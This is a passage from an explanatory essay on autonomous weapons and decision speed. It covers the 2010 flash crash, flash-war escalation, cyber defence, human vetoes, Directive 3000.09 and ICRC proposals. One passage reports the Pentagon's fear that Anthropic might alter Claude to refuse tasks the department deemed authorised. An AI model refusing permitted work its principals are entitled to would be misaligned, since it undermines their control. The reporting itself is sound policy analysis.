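Nobody has fought a hyperwar, so Scharre uses the stock market as a comparison. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises two US financial regulators' investigation of the crash.

The trouble began in the market for E-Mini contracts, whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

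| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers had probably bought the first contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds |
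| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to rise |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at sensible prices |

The programs made one another's effects worse. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the company's program would try to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program would try to sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had appeared. In the worst 15 seconds, these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

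A person had chosen the rule to sell regardless of price. In an earlier sale, the same company took more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time. This time the sale took about 20 minutes. A price limit might have prevented much of the damage without anyone having to approve each trade.

The five-second pause stopped the fall in E-Mini contracts, but a second crisis followed in individual shares. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports that trading firms told investigators their systems had stopped trading automatically and their staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Many firms stayed out of the market. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a huge maker of household goods, were down 23 per cent at one point, when buyers across the whole market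 were offering less than $25 million for them. The shares were down 36 per cent before they recovered. Some other shares traded for a penny and some for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Berman, who worked for one of the regulators, found no evidence that high-frequency traders had started the wave of selling, though they had joined it. He compared the firms' separate pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people cannot see the field. Regulators then introduced a common five-minute pause for any share on a trial list whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

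### A war without a referee

Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other and escalate before anybody has decided to. Suppose two navies each program their drones to answer any attack with one and a half times as many shots, a rule that might look like firm deterrence. If one drone fires one shot by mistake, the tenth reply will be about 58 shots. If each reply takes two seconds, the tenth will come 20 seconds after the mistake.

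In a market, an exchange can stop everyone at once, and a regulator can make all the exchanges adopt the same rule. But as Scharre said of war, "There's no rough way to call timeout." Two governments could agree on a pause beforehand, but each would have to trust the other to observe it. The second half of the flash crash also suggests that separate pauses may not help. A navy that switches off its defences alone may lose its ships, a greater loss than the business a trading firm gives up when it stops alone.

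Nobody could undo a flash war, either. The exchanges could cancel the trades made at absurd prices, and most shares recovered within 20 minutes because the companies were worth about as much as before. The sailors killed in a flash war would still be dead, and people in both countries might want revenge.

In some ways, though, a war is harder to start by accident than a market crash. A trading program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times, but a drone can fire each missile only once and takes time to reload. The flash crash is good evidence that programs that each follow a simple rule can together produce a result their owners never wanted. We can learn little from it about how likely that is between two armed forces, or how far the fighting would go before they ran out of weapons within reach.

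### How much of the time goes on deciding

The speed of a flash war depends on the slowest step in each exchange. If the navies in the example used missiles that took ten minutes to arrive, and replied only after being hit, the tenth reply would come after 100 minutes instead of 20 seconds, which would give somebody time to telephone. Programs that replied as soon as they detected a launch would be faster, but that is a choice about how to use the warning, not a requirement of the missile's speed.

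The same reasoning shows how much a military can gain by automating a decision. Suppose an operation takes M minutes of movement and D minutes of deciding. If a machine decides instantly, the operation becomes faster by a factor of

(M + D) / M

If an armoured column drives for ten hours and waits one hour for orders, removing the wait would make it only 1.1 times as fast. If a gun takes two seconds to turn and fire and its crew takes eight seconds to decide, removing the decision time would make it respond five times as fast. Work's Terminators would have a large advantage with the gun but a small one with the column, where a worse decision could easily send it down the wrong road and lose far more time than the hour saved.

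Scharre doesn't expect AI to speed up military operations much, because aircraft engines improve slowly and missiles still take time to reach their targets. He told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles might take several hours, and perhaps be over within ten. Even a very fast ground invasion would take days, and more likely a couple of weeks. Soldiers may still have to make some decisions quickly during a slow operation, such as when a tank comes round a corner, but commanders don't have to plan the invasion at that speed.

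Scharre expects the number of attacking drones to put more pressure on people than their speed does. Ten thousand remotely controlled drones need about ten thousand operators, whereas one person could launch a hundred autonomous ones together. Defenders would then face far more targets at once. If 1,000 drones arrived evenly over ten minutes and each took a person ten seconds to assess, the defence would need 17 people working without a break. If they all arrived within one minute, it would need 167, and somebody would have to divide the drones among them. In CNAS's article on rules for AI warfare, he predicts that militaries will respond to such swarms by using more autonomy themselves. A swarm attacking a base in wartime is close to a fixed stimulus, so this part of his forecast fits most easily with existing missile defence.

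### Cyber defence at machine speed

Scharre makes an exception for cyberspace, where an attack has almost no distance to travel. He said Russian cyberattacks have in some cases disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds. He expects attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner in cyberspace than elsewhere.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued in 2026 that some cyber defenders can no longer wait for a person's approval. AI tools can now find a weakness in software and write a patch for it, but a person still has to review the patch, and that limits the speed of the defence however fast the other steps become. The article would still leave people in charge of most planning, intelligence and logistics, and it treats lethal decisions as a much harder case.

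Its main evidence is the average time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and the first observed exploit (code that takes advantage of the vulnerability). This time fell to a year in about 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The article gives projections of one hour for later in 2026 and one minute by 2028.

These figures come from the Zero Day Clock website. According to Tom's Hardware, Sergej Epp of Sysdig, which sells security software, created it. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* lists Gadi Evron and Heather Adkins among its supporters. The Cipher Brief also cites an essay that Evron and Adkins wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, so its two main sources overlap and do not independently confirm each other, though this does not make either wrong.

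The projections are weaker than the measurements. Zero Day Clock fits an exponential curve to past years and extends it. An exponential decline from one year in 2021 to one day in 2026 would reach one hour around late 2028 and one minute around 2032. The projected dates are earlier, so they require the decline to speed up.

The measurements have problems too. The site counts only vulnerabilities with a known exploit, and Grimes (2026), in *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock*, says that under 2 per cent of publicly known vulnerabilities are ever exploited. Jericho (2026), in the blog post *Zero Day Clock*, objects that the site does not clearly define "exploit" and that hardly anyone was systematically tracking exploitation in 2018, when the site's data begins.

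Recent years may also look faster than they were because attackers have not yet exploited some of the vulnerabilities from those years. Suppose attackers always exploit half of the vulnerabilities within a week and the other half after two years. The average would then be about a year for 2018 but under a week for 2026. The site removes extreme values before averaging, but this would not correct for exploits that are still to come.

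The figures may even weaken the argument for removing the reviewer. According to StackHawk, another security company, the site's average for 2026 has reached minus 23 hours, meaning that exploits typically came before disclosure. The median was already close to zero in 2023. Approving a patch instantly does not stop an attack that came the day before disclosure. Software that detects unusual behaviour and cuts off the affected computer would help a defender more.

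Attackers are probably getting faster, and some automatic responses make sense. Disconnecting an office laptop that starts encrypting its files does little harm if the alarm is false, because somebody can reconnect it an hour later. Disconnecting the computer that runs a ship's radar is riskier, and an enemy who learned what triggers the response could use it to blind the ship. Striking back automatically is riskier still, because the counterattack could hit a hospital server that the attacker had hijacked. Malicious software can also spread beyond its target. Scharre notes that NotPetya, a Russian program aimed at Ukraine in 2017, caused $10 billion of damage worldwide.

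The Cipher Brief article argues that reviewers add little unless they redo the AI's work, which loses the time it saved. But checking a patch can be much quicker than writing it, because a reviewer can run the patch on a copy of the system and see whether anything breaks, without finding the weakness again. Software could do much of that testing, leaving a person to decide only whether an interruption is acceptable at that time.

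### What speed does not change

In the earlier rule for choosing between automatic fire and a human check, a faster enemy raises the chance that waiting will make the response come too late, but not the chance that the threat is real. So when a real attack is very unlikely, as in a busy strait in peacetime, holding fire still leads to far fewer deaths on average than firing automatically.

A very fast enemy may leave no time for a person to usefully check each shot, in which case the person should stop pretending to approve each one. The captain still has to decide whether the automatic mode should be on, and usually has hours or days to make that decision.

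Competition gives a navy a reason to automate some steps. If a rival sends fast autonomous drones into a disputed strait, software can track and sort them, keep interceptors ready, and shoot at a drone that has already fired. But before any of them fires, their approach could be a patrol, a provocation or the start of an attack, and it is just as ambiguous if the drones' software decides in a millisecond.

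## How can a military settle in advance what is automatic and what is not?

Fast drones leave people little time to think once an attack has begun, but a military can do much of its thinking hours or months beforehand. The main ways are to set operating limits, give a human a veto, delegate decisions to junior commanders, and have systems return automatically to a safer mode.

### A base beside a flight path

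An air base expecting a drone attack shows how these arrangements differ. The figures are invented. The base's radar can spot a low-flying drone 9 kilometres away. At 50 metres per second, the drone comes within range of the base's guns, 2 kilometres out, after 140 seconds and reaches the base 40 seconds later. An officer who needs ten seconds to assess each object can assess 14 before the guns can fire. He can easily handle one drone, but forty arriving together would keep three officers busy for almost all of the 140 seconds.

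A civilian airport, whose flight path passes 4 kilometres east of the base, makes each assessment harder. Airliners are too high and too large for anyone to confuse with drones, but ambulance helicopters and light aircraft use the same area at about the drones' height and speed.

If intelligence gives an hour's warning, the base commander can ask the airport to hold its flights. With 40 drones and five small civilian aircraft in the air, one object in nine is harmless. If four of the five aircraft stay on the ground, only one in 41 is. The guns and software haven't changed, but a low, slow object is now much closer to a fixed stimulus. Deciding when to ask also takes judgement, because an airport that loses two evenings a week to false warnings will soon stop cooperating.

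Bases also lose time long before any drone appears, and saving ten seconds on each shot helps little if a base has to wait a year for its guns. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

### Limits on place, time and target

The commander can write rules for the guns much as an Aegis crew does for its ship. The guns may fire automatically only during a declared alert, and only at objects within 2 kilometres of the fence that are below 150 metres and flying at 20 to 80 metres per second. They may not fire automatically into a 40-degree wedge facing the flight path.

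People do nearly all of this work in advance, and they need to know the local traffic well. They also have to consider where a shot ends up, because a shell that misses a drone 1.5 kilometres to the east may carry on into the flight path unless it self-destructs first. Someone must then keep the limits current, for example when the airport changes a route, and this tedious work is easy to neglect.

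Limits fail in cases that the people who set them did not foresee. An ambulance helicopter landing at the base's own clinic would meet every condition for automatic fire. The closed wedge covers a ninth of the horizon, and an enemy who learns about it can send every drone through it, leaving the three officers to assess them all. By closing the wedge, the commander has accepted more danger to the base to reduce the danger to passengers.

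### Automatic fire with a human veto

In the wedge, the base might let the system pick a target, announce it, and fire after five seconds unless an officer objects. The officer then doesn't have to approve shots at obvious drones.

A veto differs most from approval when the officer doesn't respond, perhaps because he is on the telephone or his screen has frozen. A weapon that needs his approval will then not fire, but one that he can only veto will.

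If the forty drones come into range evenly over one minute, a new countdown starts every 1.5 seconds, and three or four are running at any moment. An officer who needs ten seconds per object cannot judge each one. He can only halt all fire. That helps if the system has started shooting at the wrong things, but it leaves the base open to the real drones. A veto therefore suits a small number of targets. It also requires the officer to stay alert for long periods on quiet nights, which Hawley considers unrealistic.

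### Delegation under stated intent

Under mission command, the base commander tells the lieutenant at each battery to protect the aircraft and the fuel, and to accept damage to an empty hangar rather than endanger a civilian aircraft. The lieutenant then decides when to switch on the automatic mode and in which directions. If asking the commander would take 90 of the 140 seconds, she has those 90 seconds to think because the decision is hers. She can also deal with something no rule covers, such as a helicopter pilot who radios that he has a patient aboard and cannot turn back.

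Under US Army doctrine, as Matei and Reed quote it, this depends on competent commanders and staffs and on "mutual trust and shared understanding". An officer who takes over from another must understand the mission's purpose at once. That requires long training together, which a base cannot make up in the week before an attack.

Delegation fails when two lieutenants understand "endanger" differently, when the one who decides lacks a fact that the control tower has, or when the commander keeps interfering in the lieutenant's decisions. Matei and Reed also cite the concern that people who trust AI too much could end up taking orders from it in practice. If the lieutenant switches on the automatic mode whenever the software recommends it, the commander has unintentionally delegated the decision to the software.

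### A safe mode for unfamiliar inputs

The guns' software could also compare each object with those in its tests and, if the object is too different, leave the decision to fire to an officer. This could catch some of the situations that fixed limits miss.

Suppose the software refers 2 per cent of ordinary attack drones to an officer, or about one in an attack by forty. An enemy who changes the drones' shape or flies them erratically might raise that share to half. The officer would then need 200 seconds to deal with twenty drones, but would have only 140.

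The software may also fail to detect that something is unfamiliar. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that machine-learning systems give confident but wrong answers outside their training, and that neither the systems nor their operators can reliably flag these errors at the time. It reports that Maven's image software, trained mainly on images from Afghanistan, was of little use when Russia invaded Ukraine until its developers added images from Ukraine. Simpler checks avoid some of this problem. For example, the software can follow a rule to refer to a person any object that sends a civilian identification signal, without having to recognise that the object is unfamiliar.

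Somebody also has to decide what "safe" means. Holding fire protects a helicopter crew but leaves people asleep in the barracks exposed. The base might hold fire along the flight path and keep firing in other directions.

| | Work before the attack | Work during the attack | Delay it adds | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Study local traffic, set limits, keep them current | Assess objects outside the limits | None inside the limits | A helicopter fits the limits |
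| Human veto | Choose the countdown and staff the console | Watch, and object in time | 5 s per shot | Nobody objects in time |
| Delegation | Train together and state what matters | Decide for one battery | The lieutenant's own thinking time | She misreads the intent or lacks a fact |
| Safe mode | Define "unfamiliar" and "safe" | Take over at short notice | 10 s for each object handed over | Disguised drones swamp the officer |

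Combining all four arrangements at a base makes sense, but each sends its difficult cases to the same few officers. An enemy who sends disguised drones through the closed wedge exploits two of the arrangements at once. The commander therefore has to plan for the number of objects his officers can assess, which is 42 for three officers.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 to guide its developers as such weapons became more practical, and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

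The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018, the US government told other countries at United Nations talks that the term was flexible, and that judgement could consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control of each attack. The directive therefore does not require a person in the loop. A lieutenant who switches on the guns within tested limits exercises judgement in this sense, even if she never considers an individual drone.

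Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request operator input. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The 2023 revision kept this basic structure, added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to advise the reviewers.

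The base's guns would probably not need these reviews. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A drone sent to find and kill enemy launch crews on its own would need both reviews.

Horowitz told Schneider that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, and is not what keeps people involved in battlefield decisions. Separate rules on the use of force, based on the law of war, make commanders responsible for telling civilians from fighters and for keeping civilian harm in proportion. Weakening the directive would leave that responsibility in place. But a person who is responsible may still lack the time or information to prevent a mistake, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

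### A policy under revision

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Defense Department, which his administration now calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version was public at the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post story. It was therefore uncertain whether the updated directive would still require the reviews.

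The military had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without public disclosure. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes current practice as a person initiating each action, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the base's terms, that would be a move from approval to veto. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, though it mentions serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true of present practice even if the doctrine is right about the future, but the directive does not require it.

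Congress may set firmer rules. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would write into law both the phrase about human judgement and the review process, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of how they chose their targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the draft is largely based, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

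The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a September memo that sets a goal of having a path to the command in place by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports further deadlines in December. Greenberg Traurig's account is mostly about budgets, purchasing and organisation, and gives little idea of who would approve a shot.

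### Who may set the limits

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. Its strategy affects whether people or machines decide mainly by setting a fast pace, which leaves people less time to choose and test limits on automation.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system, its limits can go out of date unnoticed,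 as the base's limits would if a flight route changed.

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may also set limits. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in March it declared the company a supply chain risk, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts. A court in California set aside one such designation in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one.

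The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not do tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, arguing that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

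A supplier's restriction resembles an operating limit that the commander cannot lift. The supplier may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable. But a commander who first learns of the restriction during an attack loses a tool when he most needs it, and voters cannot remove a company's directors. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that insists on such limits, but it will still have to decide which decisions people should approve, which they should supervise and which they should leave to the machine.

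The dispute probably had little immediate effect on weapons. Horowitz said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been seeking weapons run by language models, and he agreed with Anthropic that such models were not ready. He added that a model available only over a network can hardly control a weapon that has to work without a data link. He thought the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" made the argument worse because nobody knows what it means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap.

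### Faster adoption with better testing

Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it under human control. In a March 2026 CNAS article, he blames delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, and calls it a fallacy that ethics policies are holding adoption back. He praises the Pentagon's focus on speed and says that "AI assurance processes", the testing and monitoring that show whether a system works as intended, "will need to catch up".

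This would take no time during an attack. Testing would delay new weapons, though less paperwork might make up for the delay. Auditors could check compliance by counting how many systems had passed realistic tests before troops received them, and how many serious faults appeared only afterwards. The weak point is the phrase "catch up", which could allow a military to field a weapon first and test it properly later. The Senate draft would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

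### Agreeing which judgements stay human

Summers, writing in War on the Rocks, wants allied governments to agree now, before AI is fully part of targeting, which judgements should remain human. The main candidate is the judgement of whether a lawful strike is wise, which no fixed rule can settle. Summers thinks militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. AI could find relevant precedents, point out an ally's sensitivities, and continually critique proposed targets.

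Summers doubts that safeguards and speed always conflict, but concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time it saves. A few more minutes hardly matter if the target is a building that has stood for years, but they may mean missing a commander who is about to drive away. At the base, the judgement to reserve for a human would be how much danger to passengers is acceptable, and the base commander can make it long before the radar shows anything.

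A government could test the AI critic by giving it the evidence from past targeting mistakes, mixed with evidence for sound targets, and counting how many of each it challenged. The mistakes should include some like the one at Minab, which a critic limited to the targeting data might also miss. To test the officers' judgement, auditors could check whether they recorded a reason for each decision and whether they refused some strikes. If officers never refused, that would suggest they were approving strikes without judging them.

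### Five seconds and a certificate

ARI's April 2026 paper, *Hands on the Trigger*, proposes that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this requirement if they notified Congress, and defences that have to react sooner would be exempt. ARI says people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of automated driving, in which participants did not face an enemy or have to assess dozens of targets.

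An attack drone flies 250 metres in five seconds, and a missile at 850 metres per second covers more than 4 kilometres. The exemption would remove most of the danger of a five-second delay, because it covers the defences that most need to respond immediately. For many other weapons, five seconds would hardly matter. ARI quotes an earlier argument by Scharre that people could often keep authorising targets without much delay, since they would not have to steer the weapon.

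Time stamps would make the rule easy to check, but they would not show whether anyone was thinking. An officer facing forty simultaneous countdowns of five seconds each would have almost no time for any of them. The law would also have to require the weapon to hold fire if nobody answers. Otherwise, the minimum time would only give the officer a chance to veto an automatic shot.

The Tornado shootdown shows that a minimum decision time guarantees little. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the figure at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times ARI's minimum and still fired. ARI accepts that operators need training and a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, as well as time.

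ARI also proposes certifying each system before the Pentagon awards a contract. A document would list the system's training data, its known failures, and the uses for which it should not be fielded. The document for the base's guns might show that the maker had never tested them near helicopters. Certification would not lengthen the response time, but it could delay purchases while the enemy changes its drones. Independent testers could check the document by repeating a sample of the maker's tests and adding some of their own. They would have to check again after important software updates, because the certificate would otherwise describe an older version of the system.

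### Weapons that target people

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, with people supervising and able to step in. Under these rules, the base's guns could still shoot at drones, but no software could decide to shoot at a person by the fence.

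Having a guard look first would usually add little delay. A man running at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cross 100 metres, which is often long enough for a guard to look at him. The guard might see that he is a lost farmer or has raised his hands, and a rule about movement near the fence would cover neither case.

A ban would be a greater handicap at the front, where jamming can cut the link to an attack drone. Horowitz described Ukrainian drones that can fly the last kilometre by themselves. Under a ban, such a drone could still pursue a tank, or a soldier its operator had already picked out, but it could not select a soldier itself. The distinction is less clear for a truck full of people, since the weapon targets the vehicle but also kills the passengers.

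A software update could add people to a weapon's target library overnight, so inspecting the library or examining weapons recovered from the battlefield would prove little about the weapons still in use. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* reports that Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the Red Cross, argues treaties can still change behaviour, as those on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines have done.

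The United States and Russia oppose binding rules. On the last day of talks in Geneva in September, their delegations spent about 15 hours getting provisions removed from a draft agreement, Glavcom reports, citing the Washington Post. One provision would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike, and others that the systems work predictably and reliably. Countries were due to meet again in November to decide whether the talks should lead to a treaty.
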